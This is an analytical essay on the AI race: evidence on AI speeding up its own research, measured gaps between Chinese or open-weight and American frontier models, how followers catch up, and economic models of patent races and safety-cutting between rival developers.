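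Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why there might not be one. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or research may run into a limit that cleverer AI can't remove. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it depends on three quantities:

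- how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve by 1 per cent

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is above one. If the product is 0.6, a 1 per cent improvement leads to another 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent, so the feedback helps a great deal but runs out. If the product is 1.1, each improvement is bigger than the one before.

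Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", but are getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

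Acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, the total cost would only halve, and then progress would stall until AI could improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts. They also think AI may get much better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without getting much better at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy. A country could then have an intelligence explosion in its laboratories while its wider economy grew only modestly.

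### How much AI already helps to build AI

Companies' own figures suggest rapid change. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, but its own models made the ratings and people still supervised the work. In a public report that August, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report was less certain and acknowledged that the true figure might be above two. Anthropic's September system card, the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary from November, says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

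The best outside evidence came on 5 November from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought AI caused most of the acceleration. Human researchers were still in charge, but METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from getting even faster.

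Most of the reasons for these conclusions are secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster. In his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. Salvaggio is suspicious of the timing because the assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A company about to sell shares does benefit from looking unstoppable, though METR says it had the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings.

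Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. This could be consistent with progress only 1.9 times as fast. If AI made half of the research process twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where people could not keep up with reviewing the code Claude wrote. People may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

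OpenAI's figures also show fast but uneven progress. On 18 November it reported that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate had risen from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The agents handled 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models.

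Coming up with ideas has been harder to automate. OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind September's GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

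Progress can speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that an earlier acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. They probably don't explain METR's result, because they first appeared in 2024 and METR looked for a change after October 2025. But the earlier acceleration shows that one good idea can produce a burst of progress that looks like the start of an explosion.

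Academic experiments are much less dramatic. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited some of the numbers that store what it has learned, after which its score on held-out maths problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started again from the original model, so the gains didn't build on each other. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of such research, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

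METR's estimate and Cunningham's don't contradict each other. If the product of the three quantities in Cunningham's model were 0.6, feedback could eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, but the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself. The evidence therefore supports a large effect of AI on AI research, at least at one company and on the kinds of task that benchmarks measure, but it doesn't yet support an explosion. METR still thinks the warning signs deserve attention. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

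### Whether faster research widens the gap

Faster progress at Anthropic does not yet show that anyone's lead is growing, because its rivals may be speeding up too. OpenAI's agents are improving, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to *2027*, a blog post about recursive self-improvement (RSI). If everyone speeds up equally, a follower six months behind stays six months behind, although the same delay now leaves a larger gap in ability.

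Followers can also use AI to speed up their own research. A Chinese laboratory without the best American model can still use an older or openly available one to write code and run experiments. But the leader can use its newest model first. METR found that Anthropic hadn't released several of the models behind its acceleration. Rivals can't distil a model they have no access to, so the leader may have months of faster research before anyone else can start to copy the model.

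The follower's chances also depend on what limits research. If good algorithms matter most, a spy or a departing employee could pass on much of the leader's advantage. If research depends mainly on having enough chips to run experiments, knowing the algorithms won't be enough for Chinese companies, which have far less computing power than American ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to estimate how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

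## How fast followers catch up, and what being first is worth

Chinese AI companies have stayed close to the leading American ones with far less computing power. In most measurements from 2026, the best public Chinese models are about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Whether that gap is large depends on how people measure it and on what the leader can do in the meantime.

Most of the figures come from three organisations. Epoch AI scores models on its capabilities index and lists its newer results in *Open-weight models*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model in the spring and then one from Z.ai, another Chinese company, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Stanford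 University's annual AI Index gives a gap in scores instead of months.

| Measured by | Comparison | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, capabilities index | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | December 2025 |
| Stanford | Best Chinese and best American model, benchmark score | 2.7 per cent | 2026 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, mixed tests | About 8 months | May 2026 |
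| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, capabilities index | 4 months on average since January, or 8 points | May 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, mixed tests | About 6 months | July 2026 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | September 2026 |
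| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

Comparing open with closed models is nearly the same as comparing China with America, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China. But Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and Meta, an American company, published the weights of its own models in 2024.

The figures don't show a clear trend. The gap AISI measured was between six and ten months for most of 2025 and then narrowed, but Epoch's estimate of the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four the following May. The figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic has used better models internally than it has released, so the true American lead is probably longer than the figures in the table, unless Chinese companies hold back as much.

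### Months and scores

The gap between two models can be described as 2.7 per cent, which sounds very small, or as eight months, which sounds like a comfortable lead.

On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI picked its tests before it saw any results, and included some that it keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. On CAISI's tests, the model was eight months behind. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a secret test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

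Part of the explanation is that the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in scores on an easy test than on a hard one. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that the odds of success depend only on the difference between them. By its estimates, GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half of the time, its odds are one to one, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should do so about 99.8 per cent of the time. The gap is 43 percentage points in the first case and fewer than three in the second, so a small gap in scores may only mean that the test is too easy.

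Public tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, estimates that these tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and these companies may serve slightly worse versions.

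Measuring the gap in months can also miss sudden jumps in scores when companies release new models. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. The best American model that day led Kimi K2.6 by 6.1 points, and the lead grew to 7.8 points three days later when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Kimi K2.6 was still five months behind, but its gap in points had grown by more than a quarter.

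Even Epoch AI's own figures, four months and eight points, are hard to reconcile. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Timing is one likely reason for the mismatch, since a follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and then grows until its next release. Epoch's confidence intervals also run several points in each direction, so a difference of one month or one point means little.

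A model can be ahead at one thing and far behind at another. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

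British and American government testers then measured Kimi K3's hacking ability. It was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, although CAISI, the American tester, cautions that its estimate rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and guessed six. A lag of that size would be normal for a Chinese model, so the Axios headline was premature.

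### Seven weeks at the top

In a staged race, a company that loses the lead should be able to win it back. Among American companies this happens often. By Epoch's count, the lead on its capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later.

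Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Between November 2025 and March 2026 the lead went from Google to OpenAI, to Google and back to OpenAI, each time by about one point, well within the margin of error. The companies may have been roughly level throughout. This also counts against the idea of a single prize, because no company turned a brief lead in models into a lasting one.

The turnover is much weaker evidence about America and China. Most of the changes were from one American company to another, and Epoch found that every frontier model from 2023 up to December 2025 was American. China has stayed close behind on this index without taking the lead. It may be saving effort by following, or it may be unable to overtake.

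### How followers catch up

The easiest thing to learn from a rival is that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it had built it. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more time to think would help, but rivals couldn't be sure it was worth a large investment. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, just four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Hiroshima had helped Soviet physicists in the same way, by showing them that an atomic bomb could work.

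Companies also publish their methods. In 2017 Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models.

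Distillation helps the follower more. According to Epoch, DeepSeek used R1's answers to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model stores) scored 94 per cent on a maths test, against 97 for R1. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond it scored 62 per cent, against R1's 72. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 per cent in maths but 34 per cent in science. Distillation seems to transfer a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge, and it works less well as the copy gets smaller.

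Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an interest in tighter restrictions, but if its figures are right, the quantities are large enough to matter. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, while about four billion were enough to distil R1. A follower can't learn everything this way, because good reasoning models also need a great deal of practice by trial and error, which the follower has to fund itself.

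Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but higher pay tends to draw them towards the leader. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Theft is harder to measure because some cases may have gone unnoticed. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known case in which someone broke into a leading AI company and stole its data. Anyone who copied a model's weights would avoid the cost of training it but would still need chips to run it.

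Chinese companies also get American chips despite the export controls, by smuggling them or renting them in foreign data centres. This is the only one of these channels that directly eases their main handicap, a shortage of compute.

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai put together. AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, so a company with less can test fewer ideas. Even if its researchers understood a new American model on the day it came out, they might need three months to train their own, and the Americans would be working on the next one by then.

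Epoch estimates that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. This would explain why followers stay close but rarely overtake. Epoch also thinks the lag has been fairly steady because the difference in compute has too. Since American companies are now building enormous data centres, it doubts that China will narrow the gap in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be "actually widening".

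All of this describes followers who can learn from American models. How far behind China would be without them is a separate question that is important for export controls.

### What a few months' lead buys

Being slightly ahead has been worth a great deal of money. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai, whose best model CAISI judged to be about six months behind, earned $105 million in the whole of 2025, which is hundreds of times less. The comparison is unfair to Z.ai, because the dates differ and its revenue has been doubling every year, but the gap is still very large.

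That premium may not last, because customers may well stop paying it once a cheaper model is good enough. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

This is already happening in one part of the market. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. It noted that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model available. But the OpenRouter ranking leaves out much of the demand for American models. Epoch points out, for example, that most Claude users don't access it through OpenRouter.

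A lead also gives defenders time. If the best closed models can find a weakness in a bank's software, the bank has a few months to repair it before anyone can download a model with the same skill and remove its safeguards. AISI regards the four to seven months as a window of this kind. Attacks are also getting cheap. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack.

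In this case, being first gives a useful but temporary advantage. A government with the best hacking models could also use its months in the lead to attack its rivals, but they would soon have similar models and a reason to retaliate.

### Inventing and adopting

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain less from inventing an important technology than from spreading it through their economies. Steam power, electricity and computers were useful in almost every industry, but each industry had to change its machines, workplaces and training before it gained much. This took decades, and by then the original invention had long stopped being a secret. Ding thinks the older theory, that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits before others catch up, misses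 how these general-purpose technologies work.

His best-known case is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914, when it overtook Britain as the leading economy. It did so even though German companies came to dominate synthetic dyes and much of the rest of the chemical industry, which the older theory would treat as the most important industry to lead. Ding credits machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal accurately enough to make interchangeable parts. British engineers had invented many of the early ones, but Americans used them more widely, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Ding attributes this largely to the number of ordinary mechanical engineers America trained, and doesn't think it had better scientists.

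The case supports the idea that a country can become the leading power without leading in invention. But the slow spread of electricity isn't strong evidence about how fast AGI would spread, because AGI could help with its own adoption. In Ding's account, adoption is slow because it depends on large numbers of trained people, and AGI, by definition, could do much of their thinking. If it could redesign a factory's software and train the staff, the country with the best AI might also adopt it fastest. That country would still have to replace machines, get permits and persuade managers, so adoption probably wouldn't be instant.

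Kahl and Mitre apply a similar idea to the contest with China. Most of their five races are about using AI:

- **Inventing the best models.** America has a narrow lead, which Chinese innovation and theft could remove.
- **Using AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies.** American agencies buy technology slowly and don't get the newest models early, while China's government can direct commercial technology to its military.
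- **Using AI across the economy.** America is strong in software, but China is ahead in manufacturing and in robots.
- **Supplying other countries.** American companies concentrate on rich customers, which leaves poorer countries open to subsidised Chinese systems that are good enough.
- **The race to the bottom.** Both countries are tempted to cut corners on safety, and neither should want to win.

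Kahl and Mitre say that being first may not be decisive as good models become easier to get, and in *The Myth of the AI Race* Kahl rejects the idea of a single finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise argues that America should prepare for an "AI diffusion marathon", a long effort to spread AI through the economy. It says that many people in national security instead expect a sprint to AGI that will be over within a few years.

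Arbel and Tokson reach a similar position by looking at the market. Users also care about price, speed and reliability, and they can switch models easily. AI has few of the network effects that kept people on Windows. They accept that an American lead is worth having but consider it no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry. That seems right for chatbots and coding tools, but less convincing for hacking or weapons design, where the second-best system may fail completely against the best.

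These writers disagree about who would win a contest decided by adoption. Kahl and Mitre worry that China has structural advantages. Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that people who look only at its inventions overrate its power. For example, its consumers took up mobile payments very quickly, but its companies adopted cloud computing more slowly than American ones. If he is right, America could benefit from such a contest.

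### What China seems to be aiming for

China's official plans heavily emphasise applying AI. In August 2025 its State Council, the national cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The target was for use of devices, software agents and other AI applications to reach more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan doesn't include a crash programme to build AGI before the United States does.

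China also has many machines that AI could run. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Kahl and Mitre describe Chinese "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so these figures are better evidence of China's capacity to automate than of a lead in AI. China's ageing workforce gives it a reason to automate, while American politicians worry more about unemployment.

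China is also interested in the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. Epoch sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the government is moving in the same direction. China's emphasis on cheap models and practical uses may be partly due to a shortage of advanced chips, and its priorities could change if it had more of them.

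The evidence suggests that China's government has put more effort into spreading AI than into reaching AGI first. This makes a race for a single prize less likely for now, but it doesn't show how Beijing would react if an American breakthrough looked close.

### Why past gaps may mislead

People who fear a decisive breakthrough can reasonably reply that the measured gaps come mostly from a period when AI did little AI research, so they may be a poor guide to a period when AI does most of it.

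The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a follower six months behind is about seven points behind. If all progress became 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, a six-month lag would be a gap of about 13 points. If it became ten times as fast, the gap would be 70 points, about twice the distance between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Nobody has observed anything close to a tenfold acceleration, but a short lag isn't reassuring in itself, because the same lag means a larger gap when progress is faster.

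The lag in months could also grow, because the leader has more chips and can run more copies of the best AI as researchers. In April 2026 Epoch thought the benefit of doing so was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Slow adoption would still protect the follower in most areas, since even a much better AI can't build a shipyard in six months. Hacking is the clearest exception, because a state can use a better model on the day it gets one. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. On a real network, an attacker whose model stalled like this might get in but fail to complete the theft.

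So far, the evidence of leaders pulling away is thin. Epoch's index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024. In April 2026 AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and said it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match them. By October Epoch estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on hacking. That is within the range AISI had found in July, although the tests were different.

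Mowshowitz thinks followers are fewer months behind than they used to be, but warns that "the months are denser now". If he is right, the gap in ability could grow even without followers falling more months behind. The clearest warning that a leader was pulling ahead would be followers taking longer to match each new release, though a company that stopped releasing its best models could pull ahead without outsiders noticing.

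## How the shape of a race changes what the racers do

A follower that is seven months behind can keep going, give up or take risks to catch up. Its choice depends partly on where in the race the prizes come and on whether it can still get ahead. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s by studying firms that compete for patents, and researchers have since built similar models of the AI race.

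### When a small lead ends the race

A patent race is close to a pure single-prize race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start in such a race can make the follower quit at once.

Suppose two firms are looking for the same drug, and one started a week earlier. Both work at the same pace, and each firm's chance of a discovery rises with its experience, so the earlier firm always has slightly better odds. The patent would repay one firm's research, but if both continued until one succeeded, both would lose money on average. Because research becomes more promising with experience, each firm would eventually reach a point where continuing was worthwhile even against a rival. The earlier firm would get there a week sooner and never quit after that, so the later firm, which would still expect to lose money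 by continuing, would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm quits at the beginning, even though it had almost an even chance of making the discovery first.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

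In the AI race, by contrast, followers keep spending, and the lead among American companies changes every few weeks. Fudenberg and colleagues' result holds only if the race is too expensive for two firms to stay in, and investors evidently think that AI can support several. Quitting may also be worse for a government than for a firm, because a firm that abandons a patent race loses nothing more, while a country that fears domination by a rival still faces that danger after dropping out.

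### How a follower can get back in front

Fudenberg and colleagues argue that even a follower with a fair chance of winning from behind will drop out unless it has some hope of becoming the favourite.

A less experienced firm might get ahead by luck if the race has stages. Suppose two firms must first find a promising molecule and then turn it into a drug. If the less experienced firm finds the molecule first, it takes the lead, and the other firm may be the one to quit.

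Secrecy can also help the follower. Suppose firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, and in each period they can take one step or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost. Two firms that are level both sprint, as long as the end isn't too far away. A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes sprints, hoping to catch a leader that takes only one step to save money. A firm two steps behind always quits, because even a sprint would leave it behind. The shorter the delay, the smaller the lead that ends the race. AI companies can hide a better model for months, so by this logic they should keep racing even when the gaps between them are fairly large.

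*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) models a race in which firms choose how hard to work at each point. In its example, the first firm to finish three stages wins, and a firm that works harder is more likely to finish its next stage soon. The table shows each firm's effort, scaled so that 100 is the effort each firm makes when both have one stage left. The leader's chances of winning are calculated from these effort levels, and the last column gives its chances if every stage were a coin toss.

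| Stages left | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning | Chance with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 2, follower 3 | 46 | 28 | 77% | 69% |
| Leader 1, follower 2 | 57 | 38 | 80% | 75% |
| Leader 1, follower 3 | 25 | 10 | 94% | 88% |

Winning the first stage raises a firm's chance of winning the race from 50 to 77 per cent, although the firm has become no better at research. About eight of those 27 points come from the follower trying less hard than the leader. A lead can therefore reinforce itself a little even without AI that speeds up research. Both firms also try less hard as the gap widens, so races are most intense when the firms are close.

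In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found the same pattern in two models, though in one only under certain conditions. But in a laboratory test of the theory, reported in a paper also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders didn't invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race didn't approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Falling behind may discourage people less than the theory predicts.

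### When one race leads to the next

AI companies compete for one model after another, and no single patent ends the contest. Vickers also studied this kind of sequence, with two firms bidding for each new technology. The winner replaces its old technology, and the loser keeps what it has. He found that one firm can become increasingly dominant when competition for customers is fierce, while the firms can take turns in the lead when it is milder.

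An example with invented numbers shows why. The leader's technology is at level 2, the follower's is at level 1, and the next patent is for level 3. If all customers go to the better firm, its profit depends on how far ahead it is. The leader would be two levels ahead if it won the patent and would earn nothing if it lost, so the patent is worth 2 to it. The follower would be only one level ahead if it won, so the patent is worth 1 to it, and the leader outbids it. But if each firm's profit depends only on its own technology, the patent is worth 1 to the leader, which would move up one level, and 2 to the follower, which would move up two. The follower then bids more and takes the lead.

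Military rivals may be in a third position, because being behind also harms them. If a country's gain when ahead, or its loss when behind, equals the size of the gap, winning the next step is worth 3 to either country, so neither has a stronger motive to win it.

Delbono (1989), in *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races*, extended the analysis to firms whose profits depend on their technological history, and also found that the leader pulls away under some conditions and the rival catches up under others. A race with many stages therefore doesn't necessarily stay open.

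### Why rivals cut safety

In the patent models, firms choose how much to spend. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a race in which teams choose how careful to be.

Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. The team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

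Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With five teams, an *e* of 1 and a μ of 2, each team chooses an *s* of 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

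The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Teams know their own capability | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples so does having fewer teams. A higher μ would also help, because skill would then matter more than recklessness. More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close can be fairly sure that cutting safety would change the result, while a team that knows nothing can't tell.

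When everybody knows everything, the best team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a team a quarter of a point ahead accepts a 75 per cent chance of disaster, while one a full point ahead takes no risk. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea that a healthy lead allows caution. It also suggests that two rivals who learned they were almost level would behave much worse than two who weren't sure.

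The rule has exceptions. When both enmity and μ are low, letting teams know everything can be safer than letting them know only about themselves. Information also has the opposite effect in the patent models, because a follower that can see it is behind gives up, which lets the leader slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can quit, and safety is the only thing a team can give up to get ahead. A government can't decide from theory alone whether to publish how close its rivals are.

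### Smaller prizes along the way

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams get nothing until one of them finishes. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) analyses a race in which developers also receive a benefit in every round. Developers can act safely or unsafely, and they tend to copy whichever approach does better. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings.

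A follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), models races that last either 100 rounds or a million, with a benefit of 4 in each round and a final prize of 10,000. Averaged over the short race, the prize is worth 100 per round, so the smaller benefits hardly matter and the contest is close to a single-prize race. Over the long race, the prize averages only 0.01 per round, and almost all the value comes from the benefits in each round.

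The short race creates a dilemma. If unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones, all developers would be better off being safe when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But they choose to be safe only when it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between these two thresholds, they take risks that leave them all worse off. If *s* is 1.5, that range is from 33 to 78 per cent.

The gap arises because a safe developer gets none of the prize if its rival is unsafe. Two safe developers expect 50 each per round, two unsafe ones expect 75 each because they finish sooner, and an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets the whole 150. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, its average payoff is 25 from being safe and 112.5 from being unsafe, before allowing for disaster. Being unsafe therefore has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of avoiding disaster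 is above 22 per cent.

A simplified version of the long race shows how much the benefits along the way can help. Suppose rivals divide a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and being safe costs 1 per round. Two safe rivals keep 1 each after costs, while two unsafe ones get 2 each if they avoid disaster. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 2.4 if it avoids disaster, and the safe one keeps 0.6. Developers now take risks that hurt them all only when the chance of disaster is between 50 and 64 per cent. This range is narrower than before mainly because the loser still gets something.

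These thresholds are based only on what the developers gain and lose. By this standard, a 30 per cent chance of disaster would be acceptable in the short race because the developers get their prize sooner, though other people harmed by the disaster might not accept that risk.

### What second place is worth

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The RAND report uses four letters:

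- *A* is what the first country gets.
- *B* is what the second country gets, mainly from using AGI once it exists.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when the other accelerates. It is always below one half.
- *c* is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates, for example from an AI that nobody controls.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates while the other holds back raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the country breaks even when this equals *c*.

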